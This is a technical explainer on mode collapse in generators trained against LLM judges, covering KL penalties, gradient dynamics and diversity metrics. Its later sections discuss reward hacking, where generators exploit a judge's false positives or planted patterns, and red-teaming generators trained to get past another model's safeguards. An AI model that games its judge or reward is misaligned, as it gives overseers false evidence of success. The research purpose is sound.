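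The yes-probability measures how sure the judge is of its answer, so a story that scores 0.99 is not necessarily more hopeful than one that scores 0.95. The judge may be surer of a story because it uses the word "hope" or has no subplot. *Generative Verifiers* valued the yes-probability because it softens borderline mistakes, and it may well do that. But it also ranks outputs that all deserve a yes, and if the penalty is weak, the generator almost stops producing the lower-ranked ones.

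Switching to verdicts avoids this only if the judge always gives the same output the same verdict. If the judge samples its reply and says yes to B 95% of the time and to C 99% of the time, their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.99. The objective depends only on each output's average reward, so its optimum is the one in the last two rows of the table. A judge that always gives its most probable answer would accept both every time and leave their ratio unchanged.

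GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides the reward term by the group's standard deviation but, in *DeepSeekMath*'s version, not the KL penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the reward term grows a hundredfold relative to the penalty, so a nominal β of 0.04 acts roughly like 0.0004. With yes-probabilities as rewards, this is most likely late in training, when nearly every story scores high.

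### Why training misses the filtered model

If a stable binary reward and a KL penalty lead to the filtered model, collapse under those conditions needs another explanation. Dymetman's explanation is that the optimum is the best of all possible distributions over outputs, but a real generator is a network that picks one token at a time and can produce only some of those distributions.

To reproduce the filtered model exactly, the generator would have to multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the chance that a story continuing from that token earns a yes, and then renormalise. Even in the first sentence about the lighthouse keeper, it would need to account for how often each possible next word leads to a hopeful story. Repeating one story is much easier, because the generator only has to put nearly all its probability on one token at each position. Dymetman cites proofs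 that, for some base models and some quite simple acceptance rules, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model. This is called *misspecification*, which means that the distributions the network can produce do not include the target.

When training can't reach the target, the objective may favour a poor substitute. Dymetman compares two candidates in the five-output example. The *faithful* candidate copies the filtered model 93% of the time and writes D or E otherwise, so its acceptance rate is 0.93. The *concentrated* candidate writes C 88% of the time, A and B 5% each, and D and E 1% each, so its acceptance rate is 0.98. He measures each candidate's distance from the filtered model by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is 0.07 for the faithful candidate and 0.54 for the concentrated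 one.

Their divergences from the base model are about 0.44 and 1.22, so their scores are 0.93 − 0.44β and 0.98 − 1.22β. The concentrated candidate scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of acceptance then outweigh its large loss of variety. The filtered model would score higher than both at any β that small, but that does not help if the network cannot produce it.

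Dymetman then trained a generator small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns a reward if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The generator is a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token directly when it picks the last. He started it from a close approximation of a base model whose outputs passed about 35% of the time, and optimised the penalised objective at different values of β. At β = 0.2, the generator put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six valid sequences.

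The bigram limit explains why the generator stops producing most of the valid sequences. For the generator to earn a reward every time, each middle token can follow only one first token, which leaves at most three sequences. The limit doesn't explain the drop from three sequences to one. A bigram model that always starts and ends with 0 but varies the middle token also earns a reward every time. This model stays closer to the base model than one that repeats 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. Gradient ascent therefore didn't reach the highest-scoring generator available.

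Dymetman reports that a model trained with small β collapsed even though it sees both earlier tokens and so can represent the filtered model exactly. Misspecification therefore cannot be the cause in this case. The steep early gain in acceptance pushed the model towards a single sequence before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes matters.

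The bigram generator also could not have kept the filtered model's variety while reliably earning the reward. Dymetman computed the bigram model that best covers the filtered model's outputs, and it earned a reward only about 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. A large language model is far less restricted, but nobody has measured how closely one could approximate the filtered model for a question such as "Is this story hopeful?"

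There is indirect evidence that large models do fall short of the target distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the usual objective's use of the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the generator's own outputs. It penalises the generator heavily for writing what the target excludes, but comparatively little for never writing something the target includes. The *forward* KL averages over the target's outputs and penalises omissions. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this contrast holds for inflexible models, while a flexible model can reach the target with either divergence.

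Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, with a proof checker scoring each one 0 or 1. They kept the filtered model as the target and changed only the divergence. Models trained with divergences closer to the forward KL solved more problems when allowed 256 attempts per problem, while those closer to the reverse KL did better on a single attempt. If training had reached the target every time, the choice of divergence would have made no difference. The objection of GX-Chen and colleagues is therefore correct in principle, but it assumes that training reaches the target, which did not always happen here. The experiment does not show whether training fell short because the network was too limited or because the optimisation was imperfect.

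### How early leads grow

The path of training can itself favour outputs that happen to be common at the start. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a generator reduced to its simplest form, with one adjustable score (a logit) for each possible outcome. The probabilities come from the usual softmax, and training follows the gradient of expected reward with no sampling noise. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they derive:

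d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

A is the advantage, here the outcome's reward minus the generator's current average reward. Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but the update multiplies each advantage by the outcome's probability. The more common outcome therefore gets the larger update and becomes even more common.

Suppose a generator writes an orchard story 20% of the time, a harbour story 10% of the time and a rejected story otherwise. Both accepted stories have an advantage of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, but the orchard story's update is twice as large. In a numerical solution of the equation, the orchard story is about five times as likely as the harbour story when 90% of the outputs earn a yes, and more than ten times as likely when 99% do. The filtered model would have kept the ratio at two to one.

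Sinha and colleagues go somewhat too far when they call this collapse inevitable and attribute it to the objective itself. As the rejected stories disappear, both advantages shrink towards zero, so the lead grows more and more slowly, and a run of ordinary length may stop well before one story takes over. The effect also depends on the update rule. The objective allows the drift, but ordinary gradient ascent causes it. Under another rule, the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the advantage alone, without the factor p, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their ratio.

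A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, makes a similar point about outcomes that are not equally good. In its example, a system chooses between "wedding" and "party", and "wedding" earns a higher reward. The probability of "wedding" is 0.88 after four rounds and approaches 1 with enough rounds. This happens even though the reward is finite and "wedding" is only modestly better, because the updates in its favour keep adding up.

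In a controlled test, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two destinations of equal reward. Thirty-five paths led to the first and seven to the second, so the second would get one visit in six if every path were equally likely. A generator trained with GRPO found both destinations early on, but by the end it went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. Failure to discover the second destination therefore can't explain the collapse. Neither can a judge's preferences, because the reward came from a fixed rule.

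An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes closer to the language-model case. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained it with a KL penalty, varying the penalty's weight and the random seed. By the end of training, the generator gave only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. In most of those it was 1, which the base model already gave more often.

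GX-Chen and colleagues read this as support for their account, in which a bias in the base model persists. But under their formula, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the answers and so does not remove the less common one. The runs that did not settle on 1 are even harder to explain this way, because every run started from the same base model and so had the same preferred answer. The results fit better if the base model's bias is combined with leads that grow during training. The bias would make 1 the usual winner, and chance in the early samples would occasionally give 2 the lead.

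### Does a KL penalty rule out collapse?

Some papers claim that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof. One model learns to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions while another learns to catch them, and both have a KL penalty. At the optimum, an output's probability is its base probability times an exponential, divided by a constant. The exponential is never zero, so every output with a nonzero base probability keeps some probability. The paper concludes that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution."

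The proof correctly shows that every output keeps a non-zero probability, but a generator can meet that condition and still collapse in the usual sense. In the last row of the table above, where β = 0.01, every output has a non-zero probability, yet the generator writes C 98% of the time and A about once in 15,000 outputs. Someone who read a hundred of its stories would probably never see A. The paper notes that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero. In its experiments, removing a related bonus for randomness lowered accuracy by about four points, but the paper does not report how varied the generator's outputs were, so the experiments don't settle whether it collapsed.

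Non-zero probability cannot distinguish a healthy generator from a collapsed one, because a softmax over finite logits gives every token some probability, with or without a KL penalty. In the failed run of Zhao and colleagues, which used a KL penalty, the generator answered "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases but could still in principle have written any solution.

Images and other continuous outputs behave in the same way. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a generator of short numerical codes, which a second network decodes. The base model is a mixture of bell curves, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. With a KL penalty, the optimum is again a mixture of bell curves, each narrower and closer to the target than before. If the original curves have a width of 1 and the reward a weight of 1, a β of 2 moves each centre halfway to the target. A β of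 0.02 moves it 99% of the way and shrinks the width to about a tenth. Even a narrow bell curve is above zero everywhere, so this generator also passes the test of non-zero probability, although nearly all its outputs look alike.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) offers a better argument, based on the size of the KL penalty. Its method rewards answers that agree with the majority of the generator's own answers, and it leaves the final answer out of both the reward update and the KL penalty. A generator could still make its answers agree by writing the same reasoning every time. The paper argues that this would change a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens, so the penalty would grow at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning and make collapse unfavourable.

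A KL penalty can outweigh the reward gained by repeating one long output word for word, even when the penalty's weight β looks negligible. Suppose the base model gives each token of a 500-token story a probability of about one in three. A generator that always produces that exact story has a divergence of about 550 nats from the base model, so its penalty is about 0.55 even at β = 0.001. If half of the base model's stories already earn a yes, earning a yes every time raises the average reward by only 0.5, which is less than the penalty.

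By the same calculation, the penalty protects much less against partial collapse. A fixed closing line of 15 tokens, each with the same probability of one in three, adds a penalty of about 16 units, or 0.016 of reward at β = 0.001. If the line raises the chance of a yes by two percentage points, the gain outweighs the penalty. The generator could then end every story in the same words while still varying its plots and characters. Very short outputs also incur little penalty because they contain few tokens, and the responses in Zhao and colleagues' run did shrink to fewer than 30 tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* assumes that collapse changes a constant fraction of a long text, and neither case fits that assumption.

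A KL-penalised objective does not always have a narrow optimum, although the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper might suggest that it does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the optimum is exactly a chosen mixture of two separate clusters. The reward is positive for outputs that the base model produces too rarely relative to that mixture, and negative for those it produces too often. A judge that reads one story and answers one question cannot supply such a reward, because it has no information about how common that kind of story is, so it gives an orchard story the same yes however many the generator has already produced.

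## How are diversity and repetition measured?

The judge evaluates only one story at a time, so a developer who wants to detect repetition has to collect many outputs and compare them. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for this, which often give conflicting results, partly because outputs can be alike in different ways.

### What to compare

Suppose a developer samples ten stories for each of ten prompts. A healthy generator might write a hundred different stories. A collapsed one might have a single story for each prompt, a stock of ten stories that it uses whatever the prompt, or one story for everything. A reader would count:

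| Generator | Different stories per prompt | Different stories overall |
|---|---|---|
| A new story every time | 10 | 100 |
| One story for each prompt | 1 | 10 |
| The same ten stories for every prompt | 10 | 10 |
| One story for everything | 1 | 1 |

A developer who pools all the outputs finds ten stories whether the generator has one per prompt or reuses the same ten everywhere. A developer who looks at a single prompt cannot tell the reused stock from a hundred new stories. Information theory connects the two views:

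H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

X is the prompt, Y is the output, and entropy, H, measures how spread out the outputs are. H(Y | X) is the entropy of the outputs for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. It is zero when the generator always writes the same story for a given prompt. I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much the output depends on the prompt. It is zero when the distribution of stories is the same for every prompt.

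Repetition inside one output needs a separate check, commonly the share of the output's word sequences that occurred earlier in the same output. A generator stuck in a loop scores high on this, but so does a ballad with a refrain. The check does not detect outputs that repeat one another. In the failed run of Zhao and colleagues, the usual answer was "Thought Process:", which would pass because it repeats no words.

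Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish three components of diversity, which they take from earlier work outside language research. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly the outputs are spread over them, and *disparity* is how much the categories differ. A generator that writes 95 orchard stories and one story of each of five other kinds has some variety but very little balance. One that writes equal numbers of apple, pear and plum orchard stories has balance but little disparity.

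### Counting words

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

A value of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice. *Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a score for comparing a machine translation with reference translations. BLEU combines the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a reference, and penalises texts that are too short. Self-BLEU treats each output in turn as the translation and the others as the references, then averages over the N outputs:

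Self-BLEU = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(output *i*, all other outputs)

The *compression ratio* is the size of the pooled text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. The program replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so a high ratio means the text is repetitive and has little diversity. The ratio combines repetition within outputs and repetition between them. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or a little over 5,000 English words, so it misses copies that are further apart.

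All of these scores fail when a generator rewords a template. Take four story endings:

- "Then the sun rose, and she knew tomorrow would be kinder."
- "At dawn he finally understood that better days lay ahead."
- "Morning came, bringing quiet certainty of happier times."
- "Light returned to everything; life might improve after all."

The endings contain 38 words, and no word occurs twice. Distinct-n is therefore 1 for every n and Self-BLEU is 0, the best possible scores. Yet a reader would say the generator has written the same ending four times. A list of 38 words picked at random from a dictionary would score about as well.

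### Comparing meanings

To get past the wording, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The most common diversity score is the average over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = (sum of distances between pairs) / (number of pairs)

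Sets of outputs that are arranged very differently can have the same average pairwise distance. If a set contains fifty copies each of two unrelated stories, about half of the pairs match exactly and half have a distance of 1, so the mean is about 0.5. A set of a hundred different stories, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, also has a mean of 0.5.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, can tell these two cases apart. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n outputs, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for wholly different ones. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities and compute their entropy:

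Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Suppose a generator writes four outputs, three identical and one wholly different. The similarity matrix K has a block of ones for the three copies, a single one for the fourth output, and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, because the three copies behave like one output with three times the weight. The entropy is 0.216 + 0.347 ≈ 0.56, and exp(0.56) is about 1.75, so the set is about as diverse as 1.75 wholly different outputs. Counting distinct outputs would give 2, since it ignores the three-to-one imbalance.

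The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when all n outputs are completely different. It is 2 for the fifty copies each of two stories and about 19 for the hundred half-similar stories.

Friedman and Dieng found a similar disagreement when they compared real molecule generators. One generator, a hidden Markov model, produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Because the clusters were very unlike each other, the model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, but it ranked last by Vendi score. Average dissimilarity also rises more slowly as variety grows. Going from ten equally common, unrelated kinds of output to a hundred raises it only from about 0.90 to about 0.99, but raises the Vendi score from 10 to 100.

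The Vendi score is only as good as its similarity function. Friedman and Dieng themselves used shared n-grams to compare image captions, and with that function the four reworded endings would get the maximum score. The table compares the scores on three small sets, assuming that the unrelated story shares no words with the copies and that all four stories are the same length and have no internal repetition.

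| Score | Three copies and one unrelated story | Four reworded endings | Four strings of random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.75 | 0 | about 0 |
| Vendi score from shared words | 1.75 | 4 | about 4 |
| Vendi score from meaning | 1.75 | close to 1 | depends on the embedding |

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can have a high Vendi score, average dissimilarity and n-gram diversity. They recommend pairing the Vendi score with a measure of quality. For hopeful stories, this could mean measuring diversity only among stories that human readers accept as hopeful.

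Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based scores on artificial data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They built series of five datasets in which only one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) changed, and checked whether each score ranked the five correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means that the ranking was always correct. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average correlation was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which builds a network over the embedded texts, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The average for mean pairwise distance was only about half of its average on the artificial data. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, and recommend Graph Entropy, then the Vendi score, when no single component matters most.

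One recommended measure of variety alone is Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. It is arguably too sensitive to copies, because 500 different stories that each occur twice would score 0.

This ranking may not carry over to story generators, because each dataset held 10,000 single sentences, whereas a developer may have eight long stories per prompt. The choice of embedding model also matters. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one embedding model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. An embedding trained to capture writing style could not detect differences in semantic diversity. The converse problem seems likely for stories, where an embedding that mainly captures subject matter could fail to show that the stories all share the same voice.

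### Counting answers

A more direct method is to sort the outputs into groups that a reader would regard as the same answer, then count the groups. NoveltyBench, a benchmark for language models, uses such counts. The four sunrise endings would form one group if the person or model sorting them recognises the template. Someone also has to decide how fine the groups should be, for example whether a pear orchard makes a new story.

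Counting the classes a generator covers ignores how common each class is in its output. Friedman and Dieng compared two image generators trained on pictures of digits that fall into 1,000 classes. Both covered all 1,000, so they had the same count, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, against 944 for the original pictures. Uneven use of the classes explains only part of the gap, because a score based on class frequencies alone was 921 for the first generator and 949 for the second.

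*Entropy* takes the frequencies into account. If group *i* makes up a share p_i of the outputs, then

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

and exp(H) is the number of equally common groups that would be just as diverse. With all-or-nothing similarity between groups, this is the same number as the Vendi score. Researchers also compute entropy over n-grams, where it has the same weakness for paraphrase as distinct-n. Entropy over whole outputs rarely helps with long texts. If a hundred stories all differ by at least one word, each has a share of 1/100 and the entropy is log 100, however similar the stories are.

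*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Given n attempts at a problem, of which c succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. Pass@k can reveal a lack of variety when problems are hard. Suppose two generators each solve half of a hundred problems on a single attempt. One always solves the same fifty and always fails the rest, so its pass@8 is still 50%. The other has an even chance on every attempt at every problem, so its pass@8 is 99.6%. Kruszewski and colleagues relied on this kind of difference when they compared proof-writing models at 256 attempts.

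Pass@k is nearly useless as a test of variety in hopeful stories, because a generator that writes the same orchard story every time and always gets a yes has a perfect pass@k for every k.

### Images

Pairwise feature distance is the image counterpart of mean embedding distance. A recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the developer averages the distances between pictures made from the same prompt. The average has the same weaknesses as it does for text, and the choice of features determines what counts as different. Friedman and Dieng compared features from Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, with raw pixel values. For pictures of cats, the main differences in Inception features corresponded to breeds, while the main differences in pixel values were broad ones in lightness and colour.

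Black and colleagues noticed the drift toward cartoons by looking at the pictures. A dolphin on a bike and a bear washing dishes remain different subjects when both become cartoons, so a diversity measure based on features that mostly track the subject might register little change, while one based on features that track style would register a lot.

### Length, sample size and temperature

Longer outputs usually score lower on distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total, because common words recur. If a hundred stories of 50 words contain 1,500 different words out of 5,000, distinct-1 is 0.30. To keep that score at 200 words per story, the generator would need 6,000 different words. Collapse can lengthen outputs, which can exaggerate the loss of variety, or shorten them, which can hide it. Cutting all outputs to the same length removes this bias, but it may also remove the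 endings, where a generator rewarded for hope may well repeat itself. Comparing whole outputs of similar length keeps the endings.

The number of outputs sampled can also affect the score. The Vendi score cannot exceed the sample size, so eight stories can never score above 8. If one generator chooses evenly among 50 unrelated stories and another among 1,000, a sample of eight contains on average 7.5 different stories from the first and almost 8 from the second. With 200 samples, the averages are 49 and 181. Self-BLEU tends to rise with sample size, because each output has more texts to match, and distinct-n tends to fall. Mean pairwise distance has the advantage that its expected value doesn't depend on sample size, as long as no output is compared with itself.

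Sampling temperature can change all the scores even if the generator stays the same. Before drawing each token, the sampler raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the next word leads to an orchard story with probability 0.9 and to a harbour story with probability 0.1. The harbour story appears about 1% of the time at T = 0.5 and 25% of the time at T = 2. If all orchard stories were identical to each other, and all harbour stories were identical to each other, the Vendi score would rise from 1.07 at T = 0.5 to 1.75 at T = 2.

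Sampling at a high temperature can disguise a collapse, although it also makes mistakes more common. Some samplers discard the least likely tokens, which hides rare outputs completely. A fair comparison between a trained generator and its base model uses the same prompts, number of samples, temperature and token cut-off for both.

### Two early cases of collapse

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a generator with 280 billion parameters to write questions that would expose faults in a chatbot. The reward came from a classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. This differs from a single-question reward because the classifier assessed the reply and not just the generator's own output. Before reward training, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on questions that had already worked, and a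 KL penalty then discouraged it from moving away from that starting point. They tried three weights for the penalty:

| Source of the questions | Self-BLEU | Unique 3-grams | Entropy of 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| After fine-tuning, before reward training | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| Reward training, penalty weight 0.40 | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Reward training, penalty weight 0.35 | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
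| Reward training, penalty weight 0.30 | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Human writers | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word. Diversity barely changed at a weight of 0.40 but dropped sharply at 0.35, so a developer who tried only the strongest penalty would have seen almost no sign of collapse.

All three measures rank the five machine-written sets in the same order, but they differ widely on how much diversity was lost. Between the start and end of reward training with the weakest penalty, entropy fell by about a quarter, while the share of unique 3-grams fell by more than three fifths. Entropy is logarithmic, so large changes look small. If Perez and colleagues used natural logarithms, as seems likely from the values, the drop from 8.94 to 6.81 corresponds to a fall from about 7,600 equally common 3-grams to about 900. When the differences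 are small, the measures also disagree on the order. Self-BLEU rates the human questions as less diverse than the original model's, while entropy rates them as slightly more diverse.

These figures may also understate the collapse. Perez and colleagues discarded exact copies and kept sampling until they had enough unique questions, then measured diversity. If the trained generator produced more copies than the original model, discarding them hid part of the change.

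In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller generator for a similar purpose, again with a classifier-based reward. They added a reward for prompts that differed from others in the same batch, then repeated the training without it. Without this reward, the generator in one experiment wrote prompts that consisted almost entirely of two words, and none of them achieved its purpose. In the other experiment, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

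If the remaining 39 prompts were completely different from one another and from the repeated one, the mean pairwise distance would still be 0.63, which does not look alarming on a scale from 0 to 1. The Vendi score would be about 8 out of a possible 100. Any similarity among the 39, or between them and the repeated prompt, would lower both scores.

Casper and colleagues still saw some mode collapse with the extra reward, and they also noticed words and phrases recurring within single prompts. A score that compares whole prompts with one another might not detect this second kind of repetition. The researchers illustrate the collapse with examples and the count of 61 rather than a diversity score, so we can't tell from these runs how much variety the extra reward preserved.

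### Collapse in newer generators

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked diversity through three training runs. The generator, Qwen2.5-14B, was trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty to write messages that get past another model's safeguards. A classifier gave a reward of 1 or 0. This resembles a reward based on a single yes-or-no question, except that the classifier judged the other model's reply rather than the generator's message, and the other model was also learning.

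After each of 24 updates, Tava sampled eight messages for each of 26 test prompts, using the same temperature and random seeds each time. He measured the mean embedding distance between messages written for the same prompt. By the last update, this distance had fallen to 64%, 60% and 62% of its initial value in the three runs.

The distance sometimes rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 times its initial value after one update in one run and 1.66 times after two updates in another. A developer who measured diversity only at that stage would have concluded that training was making the generator more varied.

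Length accounts for part of the later fall. The messages grew by 16% in one run and roughly doubled in the other two. Even before training, longer messages were closer together than shorter ones, with mean distances of about 0.20 for the longest third of pairs and 0.25 for the shortest. Tava therefore compared pairs of similar length in a second batch of messages, sampled at the end of training. The ratios in that batch were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 without matching for length, and 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 with it. So length explains roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent fall. The true share may be larger, because the group of longest pairs had no upper length limit and still mixed messages of quite different lengths.

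Su and colleagues advise against using mean distance, and it does not show what form the narrowing took. It would fall to 0.63 if 61 of 100 unrelated messages became identical, as in the experiment by Casper and colleagues, or if every message moved somewhat closer to all the others. Tava's count of near-duplicates suggests that copying played a limited part. The share of near-duplicates, defined by a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from under 5% in every run to between 13% and 21%. But Tava points out that a reworded template can fall below that cut-off, and he did not count templates or have people compare the messages.

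Another measure automatically sorts successful messages into seven broad strategies. At the last update, the most common strategy made up 79% of the successes in one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third, although the three runs had lost almost the same amount of embedding distance. Unlike embedding distance, the strategy shares pool messages from all training prompts and leave out failures. A generator could therefore use several strategies overall while writing eight similar messages for each prompt.

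The share of prompts on which at least one of eight messages succeeded, a measure similar to pass@8, rose from about 20% to 100% in every run while the messages became more alike. It rose because single attempts succeeded far more often, and once it reached 100% it could not show any further change. Tava's results come from 26 prompts, and he decided to stop training after seeing that diversity had fallen in all three runs, so the results are somewhat less certain than reported. Still, the distance fell for at least 22 of the 25 prompts he could compare in each run, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result.

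*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse in one part of the output. Llama and Qwen models were trained to answer questions about workplace situations involving sensitive facts. The reward came from a model trained on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, so the setup is further from the single-question case. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly all its replies with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later by "However". Many of these replies were truthful, and the facts in them varied with the question.

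A shared opening would barely change a diversity score computed over whole texts. Suppose 200 replies of 40 words each share their first five words and have no other word sequence in common. Distinct-3 would still be about 0.92, because only three of the 38 three-word sequences in each reply lie entirely within the opening. A measure of diversity among replies to the same question could also miss the pattern, because it would not compare replies to different questions.

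Counting first words would reveal whether a generator starts most of its replies the same way. If 95 of 100 replies began with the same word and the other five with five different words, exp(H) would be about 1.3, where H is the entropy of the first word. The same method works for the last sentence, since a story generator might end most of its stories with a sunrise.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to rate batches of replies from 0 to 1 for odd text, such as repeated tokens, and for templated style, then averaged the two ratings. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.30 and the smallest Llama model 0.25, although the researchers describe the Qwen pattern as more pronounced and the Llama models' habits as mild. Averaging may have blurred the difference, because a model with a rigid template but clean text cannot score above 0.5. GPT-4o also wrote in its summary that replies "frequently"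 begin with "Unfortunately", which is weaker than "nearly all". Counting the replies that begin this way would have shown how common the opening was.

### Why reward variance is only a stand-in

Measuring the variance of the reward is cheaper than comparing outputs, because the training loop already records every score. Wu and colleagues used low variance as a warning sign in their image experiments. With a reward of 0 or 1, however, the variance over a set of outputs depends only on the share p that earned a yes:

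variance = p(1 − p)

The variance of a yes-or-no reward depends only on the acceptance rate, so it adds no information about diversity. If half of the outputs earn a yes, the variance is 0.25 whether the accepted stories are all different or all the same.

Identical outputs can also produce a high variance in the judge's verdicts. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the judge accepted about 90% of the generator's replies, nearly all of which were the same two words. Whether the judge accepted them depended on the problem and the reference answer. The variance in verdicts across problems was therefore about 0.09, the same as for a generator that gives a different answer every time and is right 90% of the time. The same can happen with a judge of hopeful stories if the judge sees the prompt as well as the story, or if it samples its verdict.

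In Tava's runs, reward variance rose while diversity fell. Between early and late training, the share of groups of messages written for the same prompt that contained both successes and failures rose from 39% to 89%. The typical success rate rose from about 4% to 40%, which implies that variance rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Over the same period, the mean embedding distance among the training messages fell by about a third. A developer who relied on reward variance as a measure of diversity would have concluded that the generator was becoming more diverse.

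Graded rewards contain more information, but their variance also depends on how finely the judge distinguishes between outputs. A judge that scores every clearly hopeful story 0.99 produces almost no variance, however varied the stories are. A judge that reacts to small changes in wording can give a wide range of scores to rewordings of a single template.

If a judge always gives the same text the same score, complete collapse on a prompt, where every output is identical, makes the variance of that prompt's scores zero. Nonzero variance therefore rules out complete collapse, but not the partial narrowing that Tava measured.

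## Which weakness does the generator exploit first?

Diversity scores can show that a generator has narrowed to one form of output, but only after it has happened. Predicting which form will take over would be more useful. A list of the judge's flaws isn't enough to predict this, because most judges accept several kinds of bad output, while a collapsed generator usually produces only one or two of them.

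Two experiments from 2026 address this question. Lyu and colleagues taught a generator some ready-made exploits and watched which one spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known preference into the judge instead of teaching the generator exploits.

### Exposure

Reward training can strengthen a bad output only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get the number of wrong rewards a pattern should earn per training step at the start:

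exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the generator writes the pattern before reward training. The false-positive rate here is for one exact string, such as "Thought process:", not a general type of exploit.

Suppose a generator produces 256 outputs per step. It writes one pattern 4% of the time, and the judge accepts that pattern in 63% of cases. It writes another 1.2% of the time, and the judge accepts that one in 90% of cases. The exposures are:

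- 256 × 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 6.5 wrong rewards per step
- 256 × 0.012 × 0.90 ≈ 2.8 wrong rewards per step

The first pattern should take hold earlier, even though the judge rejects it more reliably. Someone who audited only the judge would expect the second to appear first.

### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained the generator Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The generator writes the fourteen patterns from their judge audit so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 wrong rewards per step. So before reward training, they took 2,000 of the generator's own correct solutions, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the generator on the mixture.

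Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers prepared three versions of the generator and rotated the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This changes only the propensity, because a judge evaluates the same strings at each dose. Without the rotation, propensity and false-positive rate might be correlated, for example if judges tend to accept the answer formats that generators tend to write.

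The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained generators on a hard and an easy set of problems, for 24 runs. One of the four, xVerify-0.5B, rejects nearly every pattern and served as a control. The other three judges, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were used only on hard problems, for nine runs. The last three runs started from a generator fine-tuned on the same solutions with no patterns planted.

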